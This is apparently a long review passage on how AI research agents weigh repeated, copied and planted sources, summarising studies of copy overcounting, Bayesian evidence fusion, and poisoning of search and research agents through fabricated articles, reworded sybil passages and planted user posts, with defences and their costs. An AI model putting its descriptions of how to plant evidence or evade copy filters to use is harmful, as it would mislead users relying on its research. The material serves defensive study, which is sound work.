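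Agents' citations provide further evidence. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on recent BBC articles. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of cases, but three of the others did so in 0.2% or less. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site, so a low figure may mean a company respects those restrictions. Other outlets may also have reported the same events independently.

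Suzgun and colleagues attributed 32.7% of 1,497 chatbot errors to using a related page that covered the right subject but gave different details from the original. For example, an article from the BBC's Hindi service put the Indian share of the world's merchant mariners at 7%, but the chatbots relied on English-language reports that gave 10% to 12%.

Blocked access doesn't explain every failure to cite the original. CJR found that ChatGPT cited a syndicated copy of an *MIT Technology Review* article, although the magazine allowed OpenAI's crawler to read its site.

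Agents cite primary sources more often in some settings than in others. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,200 AI answers to questions about political parties. The parties' own websites made up 60% to 65% of the citations in Japan and 25% to 45% in the United States.

Asking for primary sources can help. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes nine runs in which deep research tools were told to leave out review articles and anything else that wasn't original research. ChatGPT and Claude cited only original research papers, but Gemini still included three to eight reviews per run. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) reports that, without such an instruction, the tools from Google and OpenAI relied mostly on surveys and summaries.

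Training agents to avoid repetition may cause them to miss useful evidence. In *GraphEcho* (2026), agents explored networks of linked evidence, some of which contained redundant support. Training made them retrace repeated evidence less often, but they also found fewer of the distinct sources and became less accurate on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. An agent that stops at the first sign of repetition may not reach an independent source further on.

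### Where the trail ends

Many pages don't credit their sources, and others link to pages that have disappeared or sit behind a paywall. Sometimes the agent's own tools obscure where information came from. Suzgun and colleagues found that Gemini cited redirect addresses that didn't show which website they led to, so a program checking the citations couldn't identify the sources.

Comparing the text can fill some gaps, but the near-copy detector that Metales and colleagues used misses rewritten articles. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026) proposes a test that can work on rewrites. It measures how much better a language model predicts a text after seeing the suspected source. The improvement should be larger if the text took material from the source than if it only covers the same subject. The agent must already have the suspected source, though, and a large improvement is evidence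 of copying but doesn't prove it.

Even a complete trail doesn't show how much weight to give partly dependent sources. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) calculates that three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time, are equivalent to 1.7 independent reports if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The judge that Zhao and colleagues use would count them as one.

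The opposite mistake happens when sources have a common cause that no page mentions. If two reporters interview different employees who heard the same rumour, an agent that follows every link will reach two separate interviews and count two origins.

Finally, the judges in these studies are language models too. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), an audit of AI citations, acknowledges that relying on a single model as judge could introduce systematic errors into its results. Kawada and Kellis warn that using several similar models as judges may add less than their number suggests. Three models checked Zhao and colleagues' benchmark labels, and the human experts saw the models' judgements before making the final selection. If the models all tended to mistake reworded press releases for original reporting, their agreement would not have revealed the errors, though the experts might have caught some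 of them.

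## Do language models count copies as confirmation?

An agent that has traced three pages to one origin should give them little more weight than one page. Many language models don't do this. In an experiment by Metales and colleagues, three identical reports persuaded some models far more than one did, even when the prompt identified all three as reprints of the same story. Stronger models can discount related reports. In another study, two of them did so almost perfectly after the researchers told them exactly how the reports were related.

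### Three reprints instead of one report

The experiment used false claims about invented people, such as a claim about where someone called Ta Tasken was born. Four models acted as judges. Each read a claim with one or more single-sentence reports from invented newspapers, then answered "True" or "False". The reports were the only evidence, because no model could know anything about these people. The table shows how many of 80 false claims each judge accepted.

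| Judge | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 reports in different words | 3 copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Without a report, the judges accepted at most 1% of these claims. They accepted true and false claims about invented people at similar rates, because nothing in the prompt distinguished the two. The percentages therefore measure how persuasive the reports were, not how well the judges detected lies.

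Copies had a large effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% may be due to chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a single report so often that copies could add little. Pro accepted every claim when the three newspapers worded it differently. But rewrites of a single story also differ in wording, so this doesn't show that Pro can recognise independent reporting.

The number of newspapers mattered as well as the number of reports. When all three copies carried the same newspaper's name, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. A syndicated article appears under many newspapers' names, so it would have the full effect on both models.

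Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. The longer prompt may explain the drop for Llama 3.2, which also accepted fewer claims when seven unrelated reports surrounded the three copies. It doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which accepted 93% in that test. Some of phi4's answers to ten copies ran past the length limit and were counted as rejections, but leaving them out raises its acceptance rate only to 61%.

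### Telling the judge about the shared source

A judge that accepts three unlabelled copies as confirmation hasn't clearly made a mistake, because three newspapers could each have checked where someone was born, and sentences this short can match by coincidence. But when the note labels the reports as reprints of one story, the judge should give them exactly as much weight as a single report.

By that standard, Llama 3.2 and phi4 greatly overcounted the copies, and the note had no significant effect on either. Flash was inconsistent. With the note, it accepted 79% of claims after three copies but only 20% after ten, although further reprints of the same story should make no difference.

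Gemini 2.5 Pro went to the opposite extreme and accepted no claims, true or false, when given the note, although it had accepted 64% of the false claims after a single unlabelled report. The forced choice between "True" and "False" explains much of this. When the researchers also allowed "Unsure", the model chose it for 89% of claims after one report and for every claim after three copies with the note, so the note left it about as undecided as one report had. After three copies without the note, it answered "True" on 59% of claims.

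Pro lowered its confidence more readily than it raised it. A false note saying that the copies were independent had no significant effect, but when a note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. This caution helps an agent reject lies, but an agent that mistakes independent articles for copies could also reject a true claim.

A plain table that gave the same wire-story number for every report reduced Pro's acceptance to 1%, even without an explicit statement that the reports were one source. The table also worked better than the note for Flash (49%) and Llama 3.2 (42%), but it had no effect on phi4.

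### Repetition against a more credible source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether repetition can outweigh a more credible source. They gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, organisation or other entity. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and named different sources. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

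The researchers then showed a social media user's table twice and the government agency's table once. All 13 models now preferred the repeated version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. When two different users each had a copy of the table, the shift was 34 points. But when both users' names appeared above a single copy, it was only 6 points. Repeating the text shifted preferences much more than adding a second person who vouched for it.

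A difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the rejection of three copies from one newspaper by Llama 3.2, a small model that was also among the 13. Metales and colleagues asked whether a single claim was true, so a model could reject it for lack of evidence. Schuster and colleagues made the models choose between two conflicting claims and measured the probability of each answer, which can reveal a preference too weak to make a model answer "True".

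Telling the Qwen models to consider credibility and disregard repetition reduced its effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues got better results by training Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. None of the models could reason before answering, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for a modern agent that can notice a duplicate while reasoning.

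### Recognising a shared origin without using it

Medical reviewers count trials rather than papers because one trial can produce several papers. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether language models do the same. One case starts with the main paper from STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. The model could then see two more papers: a later analysis of STRIVE and the main paper from ARISE, a separate trial of the same drug.

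In one task, the model saw both further papers and had to say which came from an independent trial. In another, run in a fresh conversation, it saw only one of them, judged the evidence for the drug, and said whether that paper was independent corroboration. GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in all ten attempts in each of three cases. But when judging the evidence, it called the second paper from the same trial independent corroboration in all five attempts in each case.

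GPT-5.5 always treated exact repeats as duplicates or as no change, so it could discount a copy. It could also tell which papers shared a trial when asked, but it didn't combine the two abilities without help.

In two further cases, Krishna and colleagues added trial identifiers and told GPT-5.5 to group the papers by trial. Its errors fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still credited the independent trial every time. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, continued to make the error in every attempt.

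These results come from very few cases, and repeated attempts at one case show only whether a model is consistent. The main measure was whether a model labeled a paper independent, and a model could do this wrongly without becoming much more confident. A second paper from the same trial can also add useful detail.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, instead measured how the models' choices changed. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios with conflicting reports about, for example, an object's location, and gave them to 13 models. The prompts stated which original record each message came from. The main analysis used 300 of the scenarios and changed one feature at a time. The table shows how far each change moved the models' choices, in percentage points.

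| Model | Repeating a report | Adding a speaker who relays the same record | Giving that speaker a separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B hardly reacted to repetition but responded strongly to a second record, which is largely what one would want. Claude Opus 4.7 gave repetition more weight.

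But even a capable model may respond to independence in one setting and not in another. Independence moved GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, by 42.3 points in the separate-record test, but by only 0.7 points in another set of scenarios that also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence. In those scenarios, the model relied almost entirely on track records.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models can identify the more reliable source without using that information in their choices. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two sources' records had no effect on its choices, whereas GPT-6 Sol reversed its choice every time. These scenarios have no correct answer, so the results show what influenced a model's choices, not whether those choices were good.

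### People make the same mistake

People also recognise that independent sources are better but fail to act on it. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil had participants read several accounts that agreed. The accounts drew either on different primary sources or all on the same one. Participants were equally confident in both cases, even immediately after saying that agreement between independent primary sources was more believable.

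In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann asked people to estimate a hidden value from four noisy signals. In one version, participants saw the first signal itself, but saw each of the other three only after it had been averaged with the first. Suppose the first signal is 100 and the others are 60. The best estimate is the average of all four, 70. The participant sees 100, 80, 80 and 80, and a simple average of those is 85, which is too high because the first signal is included in every figure.

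Participants could have recovered the original signals with easy arithmetic, and most had the skills to do so, but many averaged the figures as if they were independent. Drawing their attention to the underlying signals improved their estimates considerably. GPT-5.5 likewise improved when Krishna and colleagues told it to group papers by trial, though people and models may not make the mistake for the same reason.

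### Weighing reports when the relationship is known

Enke and Zimmermann's task has an exact answer, so errors are easy to measure. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* gives language models a similar test, with reports that are only partly dependent.

Each test world has a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources. Each source reads the answer and issues three reports of its reading. The source can misread the answer, which affects all three reports, or a single report can garble the reading. The researchers varied the balance of these errors but kept every report 65% likely to be right. The table shows what happens when both answers start out equally likely and all three reports from one source are yes.

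| Correlation between two reports' errors | Source reads correctly | Report garbles the reading | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.70 | 74.1% |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.27 | 68.8% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1 | 65% |

These values follow from Bayes' rule. Let a be the chance that the source reads correctly and e the chance that a report garbles the reading. If the answer is yes, the chance that all three reports say yes is

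a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³.

If the answer is no, it is

(1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³.

At a correlation of 0.3, these probabilities are 0.387 and 0.135, so the three reports together multiply the odds on yes by their ratio, 2.87. One report alone multiplies the odds by 1.86, so the three correlated reports are worth about 1.70 independent ones (1.86^1.70 = 2.87).

If a source gives two yes reports and one no report, the no cancels one yes, so together they count as exactly one yes report, whatever the correlation. The correlation therefore matters only when all of a source's reports agree.

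The prompts included all of these probabilities, the correlation, and the source of each report. Four models estimated the probability of yes in 2,976 worlds. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact answer in 2,974 of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 2,975.

The two smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted, treating three agreeing reports as 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9 independent ones as the correlation between them rose from 0 to 1. At a correlation of 1, the reports were exact copies and should have counted as one. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight, so its estimates stayed too close to the starting probability. But Opus and Sol were allowed to reason before answering and Haiku and Luna were not, so the gap may not be entirely due to the models' general ability.

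A real agent would rarely have such complete information. In an exploratory test with 998 of the worlds, the researchers kept the 65% accuracy figure but described the correlation only in words and withheld the other error rates. Opus and Sol still gave agreeing reports less weight when the described dependence was stronger. But Opus matched the full-information answer in only 319 worlds and Sol in 435, down from all 998 for both. Some of this drop was unavoidable because the models could no longer calculate the exact answer.

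### The cost of counting each source once

The same study tested a simple remedy for overcounting, an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. Like any rule that counts a shared origin once, this instruction discards evidence unless the reports are exact copies.

Suppose two sources each issue three reports with independent errors, and all six are "yes". If the starting odds were even, the probability that the answer is yes is 97.6%. A model that uses only one report from each source would estimate 77.5%.

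Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly and became less accurate. At a correlation of zero, their average squared error rose from almost nothing to 0.044, equivalent to being off by about 21 percentage points. The added error shrank as the correlation rose and disappeared when the reports were exact repetitions.

The instruction's effect on Haiku depended on how correlated the reports' errors were. At a correlation of zero, where the errors were independent, Haiku's estimates were already fairly good, and the instruction raised its squared error by 0.030. At a correlation of 1, where the reports were repetitions, the instruction corrected Haiku's overcounting and lowered its squared error by 0.030. Haiku followed the instruction about equally well in both cases, so compliance doesn't explain the difference.

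When errors were independent, Luna improved by 0.014, even though it matched the instructed answer in only 165 of 744 worlds. It had been using the reports so poorly that a partial attempt to follow a crude rule helped. A developer therefore can't tell whether the instruction helps by checking whether the model obeys it. The study recommends comparing the model's accuracy with and without the instruction, on questions with known answers.

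A gentler note caused almost no harm. It said that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid overcounting and undercounting. But when the reports were exact repetitions, the note helped Haiku much less than the count-once instruction did.

Another option is to count the majority view of each source's three reports as one report. The researchers calculated that when errors are independent, this rule would have less than half the squared error of the earliest-report rule (0.019 compared with 0.045). It would also be exact for perfect copies. They didn't test it on the models.

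The study also cites *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which measured how models combine readings from independent sensors when some reports restate others. Statements about where the reports came from could also slightly weaken the effect of distinct documents, by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, or one to three percentage points near a probability of 50%.

### Why the results differ

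The studies gave the models very different amounts of information about how the reports were related. Metales and colleagues didn't label the copies, so even a careful judge had to guess how the reports were related. The medical papers contained clues, which GPT-5.5 could interpret when asked but didn't apply on its own. Zhang and colleagues stated the original record for each message, and most of the capable models responded to it. When given a complete numerical description, Opus and Sol could calculate the answer.

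The information helped only some models. phi4 didn't use the note or the source table, and Qwen3-4B continued to treat papers from one trial as independent even when the prompt stated that they weren't. GPT-5.5's errors show that strong models didn't always use the information either. The effect of a model's strength is also hard to separate from other differences, because the weakest models in these studies were older, much smaller and usually unable to reason before answering.

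Web pages often contain clues to their origin but seldom state it plainly, so an agent reading the web is mostly in the same position as GPT-5.5 with the medical papers. A promising approach is to have the agent first write down where each page got the claim, then judge the claim using those notes. When Krishna and colleagues supplied the relationship between two kidney-disease papers, GPT-5.5 stopped counting them as independent. They didn't test whether the model's own notes would work as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reaction to the one-source note suggests that wrong notes could do harm.

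### Removing copies before the model reads them

If a model ignores such notes, software can remove the copies instead. Metales and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a language model that keeps training on the news. In each run, 500 true claims and 171 lies arrived over 30 days. Half the true claims had one original report and the rest had two or three independent ones, with realistic numbers of reprints. Each lie had one original report and ten copies. A simulated detector linked 92% of the copies to their originals, the rate the researchers had measured for lightly edited news articles.

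Simple counting rules worked badly. Requiring three reports accepted every copied lie but only 25% of the true claims, many of which had a single report. Requiring two reports that the detector hadn't linked accepted 57% of the lies and half of the true claims. A single missed copy looks like a second source, and with ten copies, the chance that the detector misses at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. If misses are independent, a forger could raise that chance to 81% by sending twenty copies.

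A judge did better when it saw only one report from each group of linked copies.

| Judge | Lies accepted, all reports shown | Lies accepted, one report per group | True claims accepted, all reports shown | True claims accepted, one report per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

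Removing copies lowered the acceptance rate for lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and for true claims by at most 4.2 points. Flash improved least because it readily believed single reports. The judges were still poor filters. With all reports shown, 41% of the claims Llama 3.2 accepted were false, compared with 25% if it had accepted every claim. Removing copies lowered its figure to 33%, still worse than accepting everything.

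The method depends on finding the copies. The text detector can't recognise machine rewrites, so it gave no protection against reworded lies. Comparing names and numbers instead cut phi4's acceptance of those lies from 67% to 41%, but only to 59% when the rewriter added invented details. Neither detector could help against outlets that agreed on a lie and wrote their reports separately.

Metales and colleagues then ran both detectors on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted the claims. Removing detected copies cut phi4's acceptance of copied lies from 57% to 9%. That figure is too favorable, because the researchers had originally found these sets of copies with the same text detector. For machine rewrites, which don't have this problem, acceptance fell from 67% to 14%, or to 34% with invented details. These results are better than the simulated ones partly because the detector's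 misses were concentrated in a few stories, so fewer lies still appeared to have two sources.

phi4 accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims as a result, but Llama 3.2 accepted 10 points fewer, because repetition had also been persuading it of things that were true. The test covered reprints and machine rewrites, not agency stories that a journalist has reworked and expanded. The comparison of names and numbers misses most of those, so they would still reach the judge as separate sources.

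## What happens when the agreeing sources were planted?

Someone who knows that an agent requires three agreeing sources can publish three. A forger who wants a loan approved, for example, can guess how many confirmations the lender's agent will look for and supply that many. Accidental errors, such as a news agency swapping two digits, aren't tailored to the agent's rules in this way.

Suppose an agent accepts a claim once a set number of sources agree, and honest sources are each wrong on a yes-or-no question 10% of the time, independently. Three will all be wrong 0.1% of the time, and four 0.01%. Now suppose a forger pays $20 for each convincing page, and the agent finds half of them. The forger needs about six pages, costing $120, if the agent requires three sources, and about eight, costing $160, if it requires four. Requiring the fourth source makes accidental error a tenth as likely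 but raises the forger's cost by only a third.

A threshold therefore protects the agent from a forger only if meeting it costs more than the forger stands to gain. A bill of $160 won't deter anyone who hopes for a loan of several million. The same pages can also fool every other agent that asks the question, which spreads the cost over many victims.

The possibility of forgery also limits how much agreement can prove. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and if it is false, there is a 2% chance that a forger wrote every page the agent finds. Three agreeing pages then make the claim 97% likely to be true, compared with 99.9% if forgery were impossible. Ten agreeing pages make it only 95% likely, because ten honest pages would probably include at least one mistake.

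Checks of different kinds can also fail together. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026), a paper on agents that read both a web page's code and a screenshot of it, multiplies the error rates of independent checks to estimate the chance that all fail. It warns that this estimate is too low when an attacker controls both the code and the screenshot.

### When one source is enough

Many systems don't require a second source. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, examined 27 cases in which a system endorsed a planted answer. In 17 of them, a single planted passage was enough.

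Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested five models that use news to forecast share prices. An invented article among the five passages a model read reversed 75% to 97% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way, depending on the model. Some forecasts would have changed anyway, since 17% reversed when the researchers reran three of the models. But a genuine article in the same position changed 22% of decisions, compared with 64% for an invented one.

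Searching more widely made a system more likely to find the planted article. A system that searched once found it in 17% of runs, while re-creations of two commercial forecasting systems, which search many times, found it in 88% and 90%. The article had less influence on each forecast when the system read more genuine news alongside it. Even so, on political questions the article reversed 63% and 74% of opposing forecasts in the two re-created systems, compared with 31% in the system that searched once.

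One of the larger systems has a supervisor model that reviews the other agents' forecasts. In 29% of attacked runs, it noted that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor can replace the forecast only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

Zhang and Stadie then tried two defences. In the first, a model filtered out passages it classified as fabricated. In the second, the system divided the news archive into eight parts, made a forecast from each, and reported the median, so one article could influence only one forecast. Each defence stopped a single invented article. But four articles were enough to defeat the median, and the filter usually missed genuine articles with one altered fact. Together, the defences withstood four planted articles, but sixteen raised the reversal rate to 18%, twice the rate without an attack.

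The combined defence therefore raised the number of articles an attacker had to plant from one to between four and sixteen. It also discarded 39% of the genuine news. Without any attack, it changed 29% of the system's decisions, whereas rerunning the undefended system changed 9%.

### Planted text in research reports

A forger can plant false claims on a site that agents already read if the site lets users post. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open-source deep research agents on 176 questions about 11 topics, including restaurants, dating apps and investments. They added a recommendation for an invented product or business to one user-written page, such as a Reddit thread. They did this by altering the search results before they reached the agent, so nothing false appeared on the live web.

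| Agent | Runs in which the agent received the altered page | Share of those runs whose report named the invention | Share of all runs whose report named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

When the researchers altered three pages, the share of all reports that named the invention rose to between 33% and 46%. Running many searches gave little protection because the searches often returned the same pages. One video appeared in OmniThink's results for 11 questions comparing products. One comment could therefore lead several reports to recommend the same invented restaurant.

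A report that names an invented product doesn't necessarily recommend it above everything else. After receiving the altered page, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%, though these figures come from few runs. In a separate test of 460 medical-supplement questions, Co-STORM named a nonexistent compound in 10% of reports.

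All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, so current products may do better. Attacking commercial agents would have required posting false content publicly, so Zhang and colleagues instead counted how often those agents cited user-written pages. Such pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research.

Blocking eight user-content sites stopped the attack on Co-STORM. The agent then retrieved fewer pages on average (10.2, down from 12.5), and a language model's rating of its reports barely changed, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But that rating depends mostly on how well the agent writes up its material, so it might not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. Filters that looked for unnatural text failed because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts. Comparing finished reports didn't help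 either, since the attack changed only a small part of each one.

### Agreement in different words

Planted passages can be more persuasive if they don't look like copies of each other. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, ten passages for each of 500 questions. Six supported a planted wrong answer, two supported the right answer, and two were filler. The planted passages were either near-identical or differently worded.

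| Model's response | Six near-identical passages | Six differently worded passages |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Planted answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Another wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |

The model gave the planted answer more than five times as often when the planted passages were worded differently from one another than when they were nearly identical. The near-identical passages still did harm, since the model seldom gave the right answer in either case. This comparison covers one model and one mixture of passages, most of them planted.

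A filter based on shared words caught all the near-identical sets but none of the reworded ones. A filter that compared meaning caught 86% of the reworded sets and wrongly flagged 1.8% of honest pairs of passages on the same topic. Catching 99% of the reworded sets raised the false alarm rate to 12.1%.

A forger can also invent evidence to accompany the claim. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) compares bare false claims with pages that add apparent support, such as ratings, certifications and user feedback. Luo, Chen and colleagues, describing its results in *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), report that the ten agents tested became worse at recognising suspicious evidence when planted pages supported one another. Prompts telling the agents to be careful made them check more but rarely made them correct claims they had already accepted.

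Adding more models doesn't help if they all read the same planted material. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), three models from different companies had an agreement score of 0.96 out of 1 when every passage they read was false. Their answers were wrong 99% of the time.

### True posts that support a rumour

Someone who plants sources can mislead agents without publishing a false statement. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) assembled social media feeds around 1,090 rumours from six news events. The posts were consistent with the source records, and none presented the rumour as an established fact. One feed reported hostages in a Sydney café and a count of 13 people. The agent concluded there were 13 hostages, although the posts didn't say everyone counted was a hostage.

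Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The researchers then combined the judgements of five agents that had read the same feed. Majority voting accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge that could read the feed and all five agents' reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. All five reports were based on the same feed, so the same arrangement of posts could mislead most of the agents.

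Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so these figures include unsupported conclusions as well as factual errors. Many of the models, including the 14-billion-parameter judge, were small or old.

Hu and colleagues then added a monitor that checked the feed for at least one post directly supporting the claim. If posts promoted the claim but none directly supported it, the monitor warned the agent, which could now answer "uncertain". This raised accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points across four models and two versions of the test.

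Much of that gain may have come from greater caution. The test had 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as correct for a rumour and incorrect for a true claim. An agent that always answered "uncertain" would have scored 66%, while the monitored agents scored 68% to 77% in the version where they did best. In the other version, the monitor found direct support in only 39% of the feeds about true claims, so it probably cast doubt on many true claims too.

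### What defences lose in true claims

A stricter rule against planted agreement usually rejects more true claims that have only one source. In the simulation by Metales and colleagues, the two-report rule rejected half the true claims, and many lies still got through because the detector missed some copies.

Trying to detect coordination directly can do just as much harm. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) tested a defence that screens documents as they enter a search index. At every false-alarm rate up to 10%, planted documents took an average of 4.5 of the top ten search results. The only setting that kept them out also flagged every legitimate batch of documents on a single topic.

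An agent can instead give more weight to sources that are hard to fake. Forging a bank record usually takes more money and risk than writing a blog post. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recommends combining signals that draw on different resources, so that an attacker who can fake one can't easily fake the rest. For the machinery maker, a bank record and a customer's payment record would be better evidence than two articles, even in respected newspapers.

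This approach works against people who have true information but no established reputation. If a former accountant's blog is the only source reporting that the company counted some sales twice, the agent would reject the claim. Stricter identity checks make each fake account more expensive, but tests to keep out bots may also discourage legitimate users, according to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of crowdsourced fact-checks on the social network X. Luo and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes edit pages on trusted sites, so a respected site isn't necessarily hard to manipulate.

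An agent can use official records to establish what the machinery maker reported, no matter how many articles a forger plants, but not whether the company was honest. Many true claims also never enter an official record. An agent that accepted only official records would reject a local reporter's accurate story about a fire at the factory that morning.

Evidence that predates a question is harder to tailor to that question. For example, a revenue figure archived before a company applied for a loan is unlikely to be part of a plan to deceive the lender. The agent needs a date from someone other than the publisher, and the date must be for the text itself rather than the page, because anyone can add a new comment to an old thread. Checking dates won't catch a company that has exaggerated its revenue for years.

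Its main drawback is with recent news, which often has only one source because other reporters haven't caught up. Judging new articles by their content is a poor substitute. When Zhang and Stadie asked four models whether individual passages were fabricated, the models flagged 98% of the invented articles but also 46% of the genuine passages. A model can't determine from the text alone whether an event after its training happened.

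Blocking user-written pages excludes a customer's forum post even when it is the only public account of a recurring gearbox fault. A milder limit would let the agent follow up such posts but not count them towards its required number of sources. The agent could then look for a recall notice or repair records and, if it found none, report the complaint as unconfirmed. Zhang and colleagues tested only a complete block, so it is unknown how much protection a milder limit would give.

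An agent that refuses to act on a single-source claim leaves it undecided rather than rejecting it, but if the claim is true, the user still loses the benefit unless the agent passes it on with a warning. Models may also fail to refuse when they should. When Zhang and Stadie gave forecasting models two invented articles that pointed in opposite directions, 83% of the models' explanations mentioned the conflict, but none hedged about the direction. This is another reason to have the software around the model enforce any rule that must block a payment or a trade.

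Refusal also makes a forger's task easier, since blocking a true claim requires only enough doubt to stop the agent. A defence that refused every question would never give a planted answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) therefore argues that an attack success rate of zero isn't evidence of detection unless researchers also report refusals.

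## How varied and how well supported are the sources in deep research reports?

The pages that deep research agents cite usually exist and cover the right subject, but they often don't support the sentences that cite them. *Cited but Not Verified* tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that 39% to 77% of cited claims matched their sources, depending on the model. Audits like this one check citations one at a time, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that two sources for a claim had separate origins.

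### Seven measures of one paragraph

Suppose a research report contains this paragraph about the machinery maker, and cites a different page for each sentence.

| Sentence | Cited page |
|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue was $412 million. | Business news site |
| That was 8% more than a year earlier. | Regional newspaper |
| Export orders provided most of the growth. | Trade magazine |
| The company will open a second factory next year. | Investor's blog |

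Each of the four pages supports only the sentence that cites it. All four took their information from one news-agency story about the company's earnings release.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Working links | Citations whose page opens | 4 of 4 |
| Relevance | Cited pages on the sentence's subject | 4 of 4 |
| Citation support | Cited pages that state what the sentence claims | 4 of 4 |
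| Unsupported statements | Statements that none of the listed sources supports | 0 of 4 |
| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to support all the statements | 4 of 4 |
| Distinct sites | Different websites cited | 4 |
| Evidence roots | Original documents or observations behind the pages | 1 |

Only the last measure shows a problem. The agency's reporter had typed $412 million instead of $421 million, then calculated growth from the wrong figure. Revenue a year earlier was $380 million, so revenue had grown by 11%. Two of the four sentences are false, although both match their sources exactly.

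Citation support and the share of unsupported statements can give different results. If the second sentence cited the trade magazine by mistake, citation support would fall to 3 of 4. But no statement would count as unsupported as long as the regional newspaper was still listed as a source.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced source necessity to identify sources that add nothing to an answer, but the measure also treats corroborating sources as redundant. If two independent pages confirmed the same revenue figure and supported nothing else, the answer would need only one of them, and its score would fall. The measure can also miss real copies because it pairs sources with statements, so two identical pages that support the same two statements can both count as necessary.

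### How often citations support their claims

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four deep research products on 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, written by experts in 22 fields. A language model listed each claim with its cited page, merged repeated claims, and judged whether the page supported the claim.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine AI search and research tools. Their judge, GPT-5, split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every listed source. The table compares the deep research products in the two audits, from June and August 2025.

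| Product | Citation support, June | Supported citations per report, June | Citation support, August | Unsupported statements, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
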